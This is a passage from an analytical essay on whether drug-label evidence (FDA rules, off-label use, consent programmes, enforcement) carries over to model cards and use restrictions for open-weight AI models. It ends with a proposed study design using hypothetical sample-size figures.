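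Developers of open models cannot easily fill this gap. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, but Chae and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect how others use them. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, reach a similar conclusion about behavioural-use licences, which they found on 12% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models they examined on Hugging Face. Software that scans code can find a licensed model in a project, but it is less able to detect whether the project breaks a condition on use. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues suggest adding ways for the public to report violations and see promise in hidden marks that would make a model or its output traceable.

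No published study appears to have compared the uses of a representative sample of applications built on open models with the models' cards. The share of deployments that are unlisted, warned against or prohibited is therefore unknown, whereas an estimated 21% of prescriptions for common drugs are off-label. There also seems to be no study that showed deployers a model's card, asked whether their own project falls under one of its restrictions, and then checked what they built.

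## What makes a use restriction bind when wording does not?

Clearer wording would probably not have stopped Nabla. A drug label's wording is backed by a regulator, the courts, pharmacists and sometimes a consent form. Restrictions on open models have much less backing.

### What stands behind a drug label?

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until FDA has approved it for the conditions of use in its proposed label. FDA (2024) sets out the law behind this in the preamble to a rule on nonprescription drugs. The agency must reject a drug if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe under those conditions. A drug is also "misbranded", and so illegal to sell, if its labelling is misleading or lacks adequate directions and warnings.

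Prosecutors can also use the misbranding law to enforce the limits on off-label promotion. If a company promotes a drug for an unlisted use, they can argue that the drug is misbranded because its label has no directions for that use. Amgen, the maker of the anaemia drug darbepoetin, agreed to a $610 million civil settlement with the US Department of Justice over allegations that it had over-promoted the drug, and pleaded guilty to related criminal charges, as Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*.

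Patients can also sue a manufacturer for failing to warn them, and FDA's approval of the label is not always a defence. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld an award to a musician who lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, a nausea drug. The label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but did not rule out the injection method that made this more likely. Such cases give companies a reason to add warnings, including some that protect the company more than the patient. The threat is weaker for generic drugs, which make up most American prescriptions. Their makers must copy the original label, and in 2011 the Supreme Court barred most claims that they should have written a stronger one.

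Pharmacists can stop a prescription before the patient gets the drug. A 1990 federal law requires states to have pharmacists screen Medicaid prescriptions for problems such as drug interactions and diseases that rule out the drug. But a pharmacist can usually see a patient's other prescriptions more easily than the diagnosis. This may be one reason doctors and pharmacists avoided some dangerous combinations with cisapride while most of its contraindicated use continued.

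For some drugs with serious risks, FDA also requires a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which can make supply depend on consent, training or monitoring. The acne drug isotretinoin, for example, causes severe birth defects, so a patient who could become pregnant needs a negative pregnancy test before a pharmacy may dispense it. A patient who ignores the warning on the label still can't get the drug without the test.

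### Does a consent programme add anything to a boxed warning?

Hoque and colleagues studied epoetin and darbepoetin, two erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), which make the body produce more red blood cells. Doctors gave them to cancer patients with anaemia caused by chemotherapy, to reduce the need for transfusions. Trials then linked the drugs to blood clots and earlier death, and FDA added a boxed warning in March 2007. In 2010, concerned that label changes were not enough, FDA required a REMS, a programme in which cancer patients had to consent after learning of these risks.

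The researchers used records of 91,233 courses of chemotherapy in the US veterans' health system, mostly from 2005 to 2012. Their statistical model allowed the level and trend of ESA use to change after the warning and again after the consent programme, which in principle separates the effects of the two.

The data only partly separate the effect of the boxed warning from that of the consent programme. In 2005, 22% of the veterans with this kind of anaemia received epoetin and 11% received darbepoetin. Use was already falling before the warning, probably because of worrying trial results published in 2003. Around the time of the warning, use fell by an additional 4.3 percentage points for epoetin and 3.1 for darbepoetin. By 2010 only about 1% of these patients received each drug, so the consent programme could not have caused another drop of that size. The model estimates small increases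 after 2010, but these probably reflect a steep decline levelling off near zero.

There is better evidence that the programme changed which patients got the drugs. After it began, the average haematocrit (red cells' share of blood volume) at the start of treatment fell from 30% to 21%, so doctors were reserving ESAs for patients with more severe anaemia. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the need for consent may have made patients and doctors more reluctant to use the drugs. But few patients were still starting treatment, and the study had no comparison group without the programme, so doctors might have become more cautious anyway. Clots and deaths did not detectably fall after either measure.

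Money may also have affected how doctors responded. Veterans' doctors earn a salary, but many other American practices could profit from the difference between what they paid for an infused drug and what insurers paid them. Among commercially insured patients, darbepoetin use initially rose after the boxed warning. In Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, use fell by about 20 percentage points relative to a control group. The warning cannot explain the whole fall, because Medicare had also just stopped paying for ESAs in patients with a haematocrit above 30%. Clinics would lose money if they ignored that payment rule, but there was no financial penalty for ignoring the warning.

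### FDA's additional condition for nonprescription drugs

A REMS that requires consent or tests usually relies on a prescriber or pharmacist to carry it out. Until recently, nonprescription drugs had no equivalent. If people could not choose or use a drug correctly from its label, FDA kept it on prescription. In December 2024 the agency finalised a rule that lets a company sell such a drug without a prescription if buyers must complete a further step, such as a questionnaire, before they can buy or use it. FDA calls this step an "additional condition for nonprescription use". A government-wide freeze on new regulations delayed the rule's effective date from January to 27 May 2025, according to Hayes (2025) in *FDA officials tout open door policy for ACNU nonprescription pathway*.

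FDA illustrates the idea with an imaginary "Drug X". The buyer answers questions on a secure website, and software calculates the buyer's risk of a serious side effect. Only people whose risk is acceptable can buy the drug. The buyer no longer has to combine several criteria, which many people found hard with lovastatin.

A company can't use an additional condition as a substitute for a good label. FDA officials told companies to write a complete Drug Facts label first, then improve it and test it on consumers. One official complained that companies often pick the warnings they like and leave out the rest. A company may propose an additional condition only if its studies show that the label is not enough, and it must submit evidence that the condition is necessary and works. If the condition later fails, the company must tell FDA. If the company does not carry out the condition as approved,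 the drug is misbranded.

Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a pharmacist to check every buyer. FDA refused because this would limit access when the check was not needed for safety. FDA lets the prescription version stay on sale, partly for people who cannot use the technology.

A questionnaire can check whether a buyer's answers meet the criteria, but not whether the answers are true. A buyer who is turned away might guess which answer was the problem and try again. A buyer's health can also change, so a company might ask buyers to repeat the questionnaire every three months, but the FDA will decide this drug by drug.

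There is no evidence yet from actual sales, because no product of this kind seems to have been approved. In July 2026, FDA's web page on the rule, *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), still stated that there were none. In December 2025, FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025) suggested that the lack of new products may have contributed to FDA's decision to hold a public meeting on access to nonprescription drugs. Cost could be one obstacle, since FDA estimates that developing a nonprescription drug costs $47.3 million with an additional condition and $31.1 million without one. The rule has been in effect for only about 18 months, so it is too early to call it a failure.

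The first application may be for rosuvastatin, the statin in the web app trial. A consultant told Hayes that the drug's maker, AstraZeneca, had already completed key studies. In one company-sponsored study, a web questionnaire agreed with clinicians about 481 of 500 people, according to Citeline's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem*. In 458 of those cases both judged the drug unsuitable, so the study mostly shows that the questionnaire can turn people away correctly.

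### What stands behind a restriction on an open model?

A model card is not an enforceable contract, as Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. Calling a use out of scope in the card therefore has less force than prohibiting it in a binding policy. For example, Whisper was released under the permissive MIT licence, so Nabla could ignore OpenAI's warning about high-risk domains without breaking the licence.

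Acceptable use policies are meant to be stronger. Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which openly release the weights of their main models, and found 127 different prohibitions. Developers of open models prohibited slightly more uses on average (24.5) than developers of closed ones (20). This may be because a developer gives up little by prohibiting a use if it cannot enforce the prohibition. The difference could also arise because many open developers reuse standard licences with long lists of prohibitions, and because the sample excluded open developers with no policy.

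Chae and colleagues argue that such policies are often not binding because users have never agreed to them. A permissive licence grants permission, so people can use it without formally accepting anything. A separate policy that forbids certain uses generally needs the user's agreement, or at least proper notice. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and a developer has an even weaker case if the model card never mentions the policy.

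A model's usage policy may also contradict its licence. Apache 2.0, which covers 223 of the 500 popular models Chae and colleagues examined, grants broad rights to use, change and share a work. It sets conditions on matters such as keeping notices, but not on the purpose of use. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under this licence, but its separate usage policy restricts high-risk uses. If Alibaba objected to such a use, the deployer could reply that the licence already allowed it. Chae and colleagues think the licence will often override the policy in such a conflict.

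Even a valid policy is hard to enforce, because developers usually cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. A cloud provider that hosts the model could monitor its customers, but Klyman found little evidence that these providers enforce each developer's policy.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with an acceptable use policy, and want websites to make users acknowledge safety information before they download a model. These changes could solve the problems of agreement and conflicting terms. The developer still would not see what happens after the download, so the researchers also suggest that users report violations and that hosting sites remove models repeatedly linked to misuse.

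### Would a court enforce the terms?

Attaching a policy to a licence helps only if the licence is enforceable. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that it usually is. A copyright licence works because people would otherwise have no right to copy the work. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect model weights, which are numbers that a training process produces. If they are right, a user may not need the developer's permission.

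A developer could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a student downloads a model, accepts its terms and gives a copy to a friend, the friend is not bound by those terms. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid people to copy material that copyright law lets anyone copy.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had sued for damages or a court order over a breach of these terms, despite obvious opportunities. The terms for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, prohibit uses such as harassment, yet many people have used such models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered this service. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should ban harmful uses directly rather than rely on private terms.

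No court has had to decide whether the terms are enforceable, so the lack of lawsuits does not show that courts would reject them. Klyman expects most companies to comply with a policy to avoid legal risk, and most individuals do not want to generate prohibited content. A cautious company might therefore follow terms that a court would not enforce. Legal risk is least likely to deter people who want to cause harm, and they are the main reason for prohibitions.

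### The case for behavioural-use licences

Supporters of behavioural-use licences see them as a way to turn advice into an obligation. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argues that licences complement legislation by letting developers and others with a stake in a system, such as data providers, decide how it may be reused. The paper also shows how a licence could include information from AI FactSheets, which are documentation similar to model cards. A developer could use the same method to make a warning in a model card a condition of using the model.

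The same power lets developers pursue their own interests. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for instance, prohibited using the model to improve most other large language models. Henderson and Lemley object to terms like this because they restrict competition, and think it would be good if courts refused to enforce them.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted behavioural-use licences by the end of 2023. It recommends that developers use standard clauses, so that differences in wording do not confuse users or weaken the licences, and add custom restrictions where a field such as medicine needs them.

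Klyman's comparison supports their concern about confusion. Amazon's cloud service distributes models from several developers, including Anthropic. Klyman lists six other developers, and Anthropic's policy matched each of theirs on fewer than 60% of the 127 possible prohibitions. A host that enforced all of these policies would have to apply different rules to different models. Standard clauses would make enforcement easier, and a company that combined several models would have less to read. Standard clauses would not settle whether copyright protects weights, or reveal what people do with a downloaded model.

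### When a new purpose brings new duties

The EU's AI Act relies on public law, as Henderson and Lemley recommend, rather than on a licence. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider states the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

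Suppose a company buys a general-purpose chatbot for office work and uses it to rank job applicants. The Act classes this use as high-risk. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company would have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, provide for human oversight and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The original provider would normally have to supply information and help, but it would not have to hand over documentation if it had clearly stated that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. The written restriction would therefore leave the company with more of the work, though it would not stop the new use.

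This rule affects only some off-label deployment. A company that used the same chatbot to suggest names for its meeting rooms would take on no new duties, even if this was far from the intended purpose. A company that builds its own hiring tool from an open-weight model will normally be the tool's provider from the start, so no duties need to transfer. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones.

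Under drug law, a doctor who prescribes metformin for prediabetes does not take over the manufacturer's duty to prove that the drug is safe and effective for that use. The EU rule places more duties on deployers who change a system's purpose, but it works only if they recognise that the new use is high-risk or an authority finds out.

### What can gated and hosted access check?

Developers can also control how people get a model. With a gated download on Hugging Face, users must log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms before downloading the weights. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time, and can ask about the planned use. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests over the internet.

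| Method | What it can check before supply | What it can check later | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA's additional condition, as a questionnaire | Whether the buyer's answers meet criteria that FDA approved | New answers, if the buyer must repeat it | False answers, and what the buyer does at home |
| Gated download | Who the user claims to be, whether they accept the terms and, if asked, what they plan to do | Almost nothing, unless they request another model | False answers, changes of purpose and copies passed to others |
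| Hosted access | The same as a gated download, if the developer asks | Requests and outputs | The setting in which people use the outputs |

Gated downloads provide the record of agreement that Chae and colleagues find missing from many policies. Henderson and Lemley note that hosted access also lets developers review accounts and cut off users who break the rules, although this may mean reading confidential material.

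Developers that host their models do not necessarily check for everything they prohibit. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though the terms prohibited professional advice. Some violations also cannot be detected from the text alone. A fraudulent email can look exactly like a genuine one, and a request to summarise a document could come from a student or a hospital.

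The biggest difference from FDA's rule is that a model developer can set whatever criteria it likes. For a drug, FDA must approve the criteria, and the company must show that the extra step is needed and works. Many model gates require little more than contact details and a click to accept the terms. The click is evidence that the user agreed, but not that the user understood the restrictions or that the model suits the planned use.

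A gate could work more like the questionnaire for Drug X. It might require deployers to state whether they will use the model to reject job applicants without human review, and refuse access to those who answer yes. A deployer could still lie, as a drug buyer could. But an employer who had overlooked the restriction would learn of it before downloading the model, and one who lied could not easily claim later to have misunderstood.

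## Which findings about drug labels carry over to model cards?

A finding about drug labels is evidence about model cards only if whatever caused it is also present when someone deploys a model. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, describe how the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have living creatures because they resemble Earth. His argument works only if the features those planets share with Earth are the ones that allow life.

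Ratti and Zuchowski value the comparison between medicine and AI because it suggests a way to test AI systems, by establishing the conditions under which each one works, as trials do for drugs. They think it should not be used to predict how deployers will treat a model card from how patients and doctors treat drug labels. Such predictions are riskier than using the comparison to design tests, so each finding about drug labels needs its own check.

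| Finding about drugs | What it seems to depend on | Is this present for open models? | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many readers skip warnings | Readers want instructions and expect no trouble | Usually | Strong |
| Understanding single statements overstates correct use | Users must apply several criteria at once, using facts they may not have | Yes | Strong |
| Experts knowingly depart from the label | Experts are free to depart, and labels omit useful uses | Yes, but deployers have less evidence to go on | Partial |
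| People who know a warning follow it more often | The warning protects the person who reads it | Sometimes | Partial |
| New warnings cut total use without better targeting | Warnings reach current users, who can stop using the drug | Rarely | Weak |

The grades are judgements about causes, because nobody has measured most of these behaviours in deployers. Even a strong grade does not imply that the percentages found for drug labels will be the same for model cards.

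### Skipping and misapplying restrictions

People skip warnings partly because they open a label to find out how to take the drug. South Koreans said they read most of the dosage instructions on a nonprescription label but only about half of the warnings. Deployers often open a model card for a similar reason, to find the code that runs the model. Poor reading skills are probably less common among deployers than among patients, but good readers skip warnings too. About a fifth of the doctors who reviewed an interactive drug label opened nothing beyond its contents page.

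Chae and colleagues are more hopeful about model cards. They accept that mandatory consumer disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people, but they expect better results when the readers are technically capable. That expectation is plausible for a company whose engineers and lawyers review every model before use. It is less convincing for a programmer working alone. Technical skill helps people understand a warning but doesn't give them a reason to look for it, and a programmer can load a model by name in one line of code without opening the card.

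People can understand a drug label and still use the drug incorrectly, and the same gap should appear with model cards. Much of the gap arises because small error rates on separate restrictions add up, for deployers as for patients. People also make errors when they lack the facts needed to apply a restriction. Many people who wanted lovastatin did not know their cholesterol level, and a deployer may know just as little about the planned product. For example, a clinic might understand that a speech-to-text model invents words during long pauses but not know how many of its recordings contain long pauses.

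Deployers have an advantage over patients. The clinic can run the model on old recordings and check the transcripts before the model affects anyone, whereas people can't safely take a drug to find out whether it is wrong for them. But this helps only deployers who run such tests. According to *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, clinicians need to check AI tools themselves but lack the training, the time and the information from manufacturers.

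### Departing from the card on purpose

Doctors knowingly prescribe off-label partly because labels omit uses that work. Manufacturers often don't apply to add a use to a label unless the change will pay for itself, according to a legal article quoted in LexBlog's *off label notes* (2026). A model developer can add a use to a card in minutes without permission, but has little reason to test the uses other people have in mind. Model cards will therefore omit many uses that work, and deployers will often be right not to treat a use missing from the card as prohibited.

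People who deploy open models will probably often depart from the model card knowingly, but they are less likely than doctors to have evidence that can justify doing so. A cancer specialist can look up graded recommendations for off-label uses, while someone with a new use for an open model will usually have to test it. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024), a law journal article, argues that off-label drug use often benefits patients, but that doctors may be unable to make a fully informed decision about off-label use of an AI device because they do not specialise in the technology.

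Specialists in medical imaging disagree about whether off-label use of AI is ever acceptable. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls it unacceptable to use a system for a task it was not designed for. The guide also rules out using a system as the first reader of a scan if its developer designed it as a second reader. Whitney and colleagues agree that off-label use can be unethical but warn that a complete ban could deprive patients of benefits. They want developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients to share responsibility for deciding which uses are acceptable.

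Whitney's position is closer to how medicine treats drugs. The guide's rule is sensible when nobody has tested the new use, but it seems too strict for a hospital that has checked the system thoroughly on its own scans.

### Who does a warning protect, and whom does it reach?

In the acetaminophen study, people who knew about the danger of combining products were more likely to follow the directions. They had a strong reason to, because an overdose would damage their own livers. Similarly, a shop owner who ignores the limits of a people-counting model gets bad figures for their own shop. But if an employer uses a model to reject job applicants, the applicants suffer most from its errors. Knowing about a warning should therefore affect deployers' behaviour more when they would suffer from the mistake themselves.

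The finding that new warnings reduce a drug's total use is the least likely to carry over. When the FDA strengthens a warning, it can have letters sent to doctors, and patients need new prescriptions from their doctors to stay on the drug. An edit to a model card reaches only people who look at the card again, and copies of the model that people have already downloaded keep working.

Giving up a model also has a different effect from giving up a drug. A doctor who stops prescribing cisapride removes that drug's danger from the patient, but a deployer who reads that a model is unfit for ranking job applicants can rank them with another model whose card doesn't mention the problem. Downloads of the first model would fall while the risky use continued. Such switching is realistic, since about three-quarters of the developers who saw ordinary cards in Rao's experiment switched models after reading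 about an incident and the models' risks.

Honest developers could then lose users to developers who disclose less. Drug companies are less able to compete this way because the FDA must approve every label.

### Does an intended use have the evidence of an indication?

An indication is usually based on trials, while an intended use may be based only on what the developer claims. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. They also cite research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim for their models and the models' performance in independent deployments. A deployer therefore often has more reason to discount a model card than a doctor has to discount a drug label.

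This objection is weaker for narrow medical models. According to the Duke team's ACR Bulletin article, developers typically validate clinical AI for a specific decision, group of patients, setting and time. That is very close to an indication, and a hospital can check whether its planned use matches.

Ratti and Zuchowski would also ask for evidence that the model's output serves the purpose. In their view, documentation showing that the data reflected existing treatment could have revealed that the pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk, was unsuitable for triage, so its developers did not need a simpler model.

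The findings about drug indications therefore apply fairly well to a validated sepsis model, but poorly to a chatbot whose card recommends it for general assistance without reporting any tests of that use.

### Can a label describe a model that people keep changing?

Two metformin tablets of the same strength contain the same amount of the drug. But anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model or merge its parameters with another model's, and the result may behave differently from the original.

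Defenders of the analogy can reply that a drug's effects also depend on how people use it. Ratti and Zuchowski quote an earlier paper's remark that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents". A drug helps only at suitable doses, in suitable patients and alongside compatible treatments, and its label describes those conditions. Similarly, *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers keep studying AI medical devices after launch because clinical practice and patient populations change.

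This reply works for an unmodified model in a new hospital, but not for a model with altered parameters, which is in effect a different product. Gerke's proposed label updates would require someone to report each change, and the original developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a modified version exists. Chae and colleagues suggest software that would automatically copy safety information to modified versions, but it would also copy any warnings that no longer apply.

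### Do deployers have the same reasons to be careful?

A patient who misuses a drug usually bears the harm, but misusing a model often harms other people. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation*, a memo based on a discussion among experts, distinguishes the organisations that buy AI systems from the people subjected to those systems, who often have much less power.

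Nonalgorithmic describes how companies in Medicare use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The companies' pay depends partly on the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. A company paid this way has less reason to worry about wrongful denials than patients do, however well it understands the model's limits.

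Like deployers, doctors choose for other people, so research on doctors is a better guide to deployers than research on pharmacy customers. But doctors usually meet their patients, have professional duties to them and risk being sued, while a deployer may never meet the people a model affects. Even the research on doctors may therefore make deployers look more careful than they are.

Making a model card easier to understand will not deter deployers who intend harm. Drug labels don't stop people from selling opioids illegally either, and people don't usually consider this a failure of the label. The comparison with drugs is most apt for unlisted and warned-against uses, where a deployer may want to avoid harm but misjudge the risk. It offers little guidance on prohibited uses. A more detailed card could help a malicious user if it described which harmful requests had got past the model's safeguards.

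### Does it matter that nobody records how people use a model?

Researchers can study prescriptions through records, but a model running on someone's own computer may leave none that they can see. This limits what they can find out, but it doesn't show that deployers behave differently from doctors. Research on nonprescription drugs has a similar problem, because a shop's sales records don't show why someone bought a painkiller or how many tablets they took.

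A lack of records can still make warnings worse. Reports of heart problems led FDA to strengthen cisapride's label and eventually to help end its general sale. Developers of open models receive fewer such reports, so they may not learn which warnings to add. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. These records could also improve model cards if hospitals shared them with developers.

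### What if a model has too many uses to list?

A doctor can check whether a patient's disease is among a drug's indications, but a general-purpose language model has so many possible uses that its card will leave most of them out. A deployer therefore learns little from finding that a particular use is unlisted. An estimate that most deployments were unlisted would not be alarming in itself, and comparing it with the 21% of common prescriptions that are off-label would be misleading.

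The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to examine whether FDA's approach could work for foundation models (AI models that can perform a wide range of tasks). It warns that FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts and that its methods might miss a foundation model's unexpected capabilities. The AI Now memo calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It considers FDA's approach most suitable for finished applications, because it is hard to list in advance all the ways a base model could cause harm.

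In her interview with MIT News, Ghassemi treats the flexibility of generative models as a reason to use labels. She argues that knowing when and where developers trained a model that predicts one outcome can help people decide whether to deploy it. This information may be less informative for a generative model that can do many tasks, so its users need more explicit directions about approved and unapproved uses.

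Ghassemi's argument is strongest for tasks that a developer has tested, but no label can cover every other task. As a partial solution, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that existing sector regulators approve foundation models for sets of uses, according to their risk. A hospital could then look for an approved medical use, and the label would not need to cover unrelated uses such as poetry or travel planning.

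Contraindications suit general-purpose models better than indications do. A developer can test a model on a few dangerous uses and warn against those it fails at, without listing all the safe ones.

### Would a nutrition label or a datasheet be a better comparison?

Nutrition labels help people compare foods, but they don't list approved uses. A datasheet for an electronic component lists the component's measured properties and the conditions it can withstand, such as a range of voltages. Deployers who treat a model card like either of these documents will look for different information and make different mistakes than if they treated it like a drug label.

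| Pattern | What readers would look for | How they would respond to a problem | Likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug label | Whether a use is approved or ruled out | Avoid the use, or decide that an exception is justified | Assuming that every unlisted use is unsafe |
| Nutrition label | Figures for comparing models | Choose another model | Comparing scores that have little to do with the planned use |
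| Component datasheet | Limits within which the model works | Redesign the product to stay within them | Treating a description as a guarantee |

The nutrition pattern fits the developers in Rao's experiment, who had to choose between two models. But a label simple enough for quick comparisons may leave out what a deployer needs. For example, a green mark for accuracy cannot show that a model fails on long documents. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about colour-coded AI labels. The interviewees did not agree on whom the labels were for. One called them "very consumer-friendly", and another doubted that a label could cover some of the more complex factors.

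The datasheet pattern fits restrictions that a deployer can measure, such as PeopleNet's minimum object size of 10 by 10 pixels. If the pattern holds for model cards, engineers would read these limits carefully, because a product that operates outside them may fail in testing. They would pay less attention to a general warning about critical decisions, because it gives them nothing to measure.

tianpan.co's *The Model Card Your Procurement Team Treated Like a Datasheet* (2026) argues that corporate buyers already make the mistake in the last row of the table. Model cards began as research documents, in which "intended use" described where the researchers had thought about the model's behaviour. It was not a supplier's promise that the model would work there. The source is a blog post, so it is weak evidence of how common the mistake is. But it describes a risk that research on skipped warnings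 would miss, since these buyers may read the card closely and trust it too much.

*The Care Label Concept* (2021) proposes labels that would give guarantees about a model to deployers who want to use it as they would use kitchenware or electrical equipment. The guarantees would be based on theory and test results, and the labels would also report the model's running time, memory and energy use. Such properties are much easier to measure than the harm a model could do to a job applicant.

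An organisation may need all three kinds of information. Its engineers might check the maximum input length, while a manager compares accuracy scores and a lawyer looks for forbidden uses. The evidence on drug labels is most relevant to the lawyer's search for forbidden uses. Nutrition labels are little help with that. Component datasheets are little help either, because a chip's voltage limits are the same whether it is used in a toy or a weapon.

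## How could the link between comprehension and off-label deployment be tested?

The missing study would measure what developers understand about a model card and then what the same developers build. FDA's three kinds of consumer study are a good starting point, but each usually has different participants, whereas this study would take the same developers through all three stages.

The success rates, deployment rates and sample sizes below are hypothetical and only illustrate how large such a study would have to be.

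### Stage one: can developers tell which uses the card allows?

Researchers would give developers a real model card and describe several projects. The card for OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, a speech-to-text model, would work well because it covers suggested, untested and warned-against uses. For each project, the researchers would ask developers whether OpenAI suggests the use, warns against it or does neither, and why they think so.

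| Project | Correct answer | Basis in the card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya wants to transcribe her English-language podcast. She will test the model on old episodes and correct the transcripts. | Suggested | OpenAI thinks developers may find the model useful for English speech recognition, and advises testing it first |
| A clinic's patients consent to recordings. Doctors will choose treatments from the transcripts, which nobody checks. | Warned against | OpenAI recommends against high-risk domains in which errors can badly affect outcomes |
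| A radio archive wants to fine-tune the model to mark where one speaker stops and another starts. | Neither | OpenAI lists this as a possible ability that it has not robustly evaluated |

The clinic question is meant to be tricky. OpenAI also cautions against transcribing people without their consent, so a careless reader might think that consent makes the clinic's plan acceptable.

Someone who guesses has a one in three chance of being right, so the researchers need to ask for a reason. FDA also advises offering "I don't know" as an answer and checking that no question gives away the answer to a later one. Recording confidence would help too, because three of the analysts whom Crisan and colleagues interviewed described the model correctly but were not sure they were right.

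Some questions about whether a model card permits a project have no fair answer. OpenAI's card for Whisper lists "speaker classification" among the abilities the model may show after fine-tuning, but then calls using the model for classification "not appropriate". Researchers should try the questions on a few experts first and leave out any the experts disagree on.

Suppose the target is 80% correct and the true rate is 90%. Under FDA's rule, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval must be above the target. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of people needed is

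(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 108.

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% error rate, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of passing (the study's power). At least 95 of the 108 developers would have to answer correctly for the card to pass. If the card had to pass on all three questions and errors were independent, the chance of passing would fall to about 51%, and the researchers would need about 150 developers to restore it to 80%.

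### Stage two: does the model suit the developer's own project?

In stage two, the researchers ask developers whether the model is suitable for what they plan to build. Some will be planning a use that the model card warns against, and the most important result is how many of them recognise this. If one developer in ten is planning such a use, the researchers would have to screen about 1,080 developers to find 108.

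Recruitment would be easier with a gated model such as Google's *medgemma-4b-it*, a model for medical text and images that people can download only after logging in and accepting Google's terms. Google does not intend the model's outputs to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, so a tool that picks treatments would be a use Google warns against. A chatbot that quizzes medical students would be closer to an unlisted use, because Google has not evaluated the model for conversations with several turns.

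According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a developer can download the name and email address of everyone who has requested access to its model. Google could use the request form to invite people to join the study and ask them to describe their project briefly. The sample menu in Hugging Face's instructions offers only "Research", "Education" and "Other" as purposes, and these are too vague to identify projects that the model card warns against.

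Detailed questions about the project should come after the developer has decided whether the model is suitable, just as FDA puts questions about medical history after the self-selection question. Asking earlier, for example, whether doctors will rely on the output would hint at the correct answer.

The researchers should also decide in advance which exceptions to accept. A developer might know about Google's restriction but have tested the model on a hospital's own scans and arranged for a doctor to verify every result. The researchers should record such an informed departure separately from a mistake.

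### Stage three: what do developers deploy?

Participants would let the researchers check their code repositories or hosting records for, say, six months. With the method Jewitt and colleagues used to trace licences, the researchers could confirm that a program calls a model, but they would need a description or demonstration of the product to learn what the program is for.

The study's main outcome should be deployment for uses that the model card warns against, because many uses the card doesn't list are harmless. The study should count prohibited uses separately, since people who plan one are unlikely to take part or to be honest about their plans.

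The researchers should also count participants who deploy nothing. Suppose 200 developers have projects that the model card warns against, and half of them understand the restriction. Of the 100 who understand it, 60 give up and 40 go ahead, while 90 of the 100 who misunderstand it go ahead. A study of finished products alone would show no difference between the groups, because every product in both groups is a use the card warns against. Counting everyone shows that 40% of the first group and 90% of the second went ahead. The researchers should also keep following a project if the developer switches to another model, because the risky use may continue.

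For the sample size, suppose that four in five participants understand the card, and that 30% of them go on to a warned-against deployment, compared with 45% of those who misunderstand it. Rates this high are plausible only because stage two recruits extra people with warned-against projects. With the same power and error rate as before, the number needed in the smaller group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 4) / (0.45 − 0.30)² ≈ 105.

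The study would therefore need 525 people, 105 who misunderstand the card and 420 who understand it. A clearer card would make the link harder to study because fewer people would misunderstand it. If nine in ten people understood the card, the study would need about 950.

People may also disagree about what counts as a warned-against use, so two raters who don't know the participants' comprehension scores should classify each deployment independently. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement as a share of the possible improvement over chance. If each rater puts a third of deployments in the warned-against group, they would agree on about 56% of cases by chance, so 80% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.55.

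Rating errors also make real differences look smaller. If raters misclassified 10% of cases in each direction, the rates of 45% and 30% would appear as 46% and 34%. The study would then need about 830 people instead of 525.

### How experience could hide the effect

Experienced developers may understand model cards better and also feel freer to depart from them. In the invented example below, misunderstanding the card makes both experienced and new developers 15 percentage points more likely to deploy the model in a way the card warns against.

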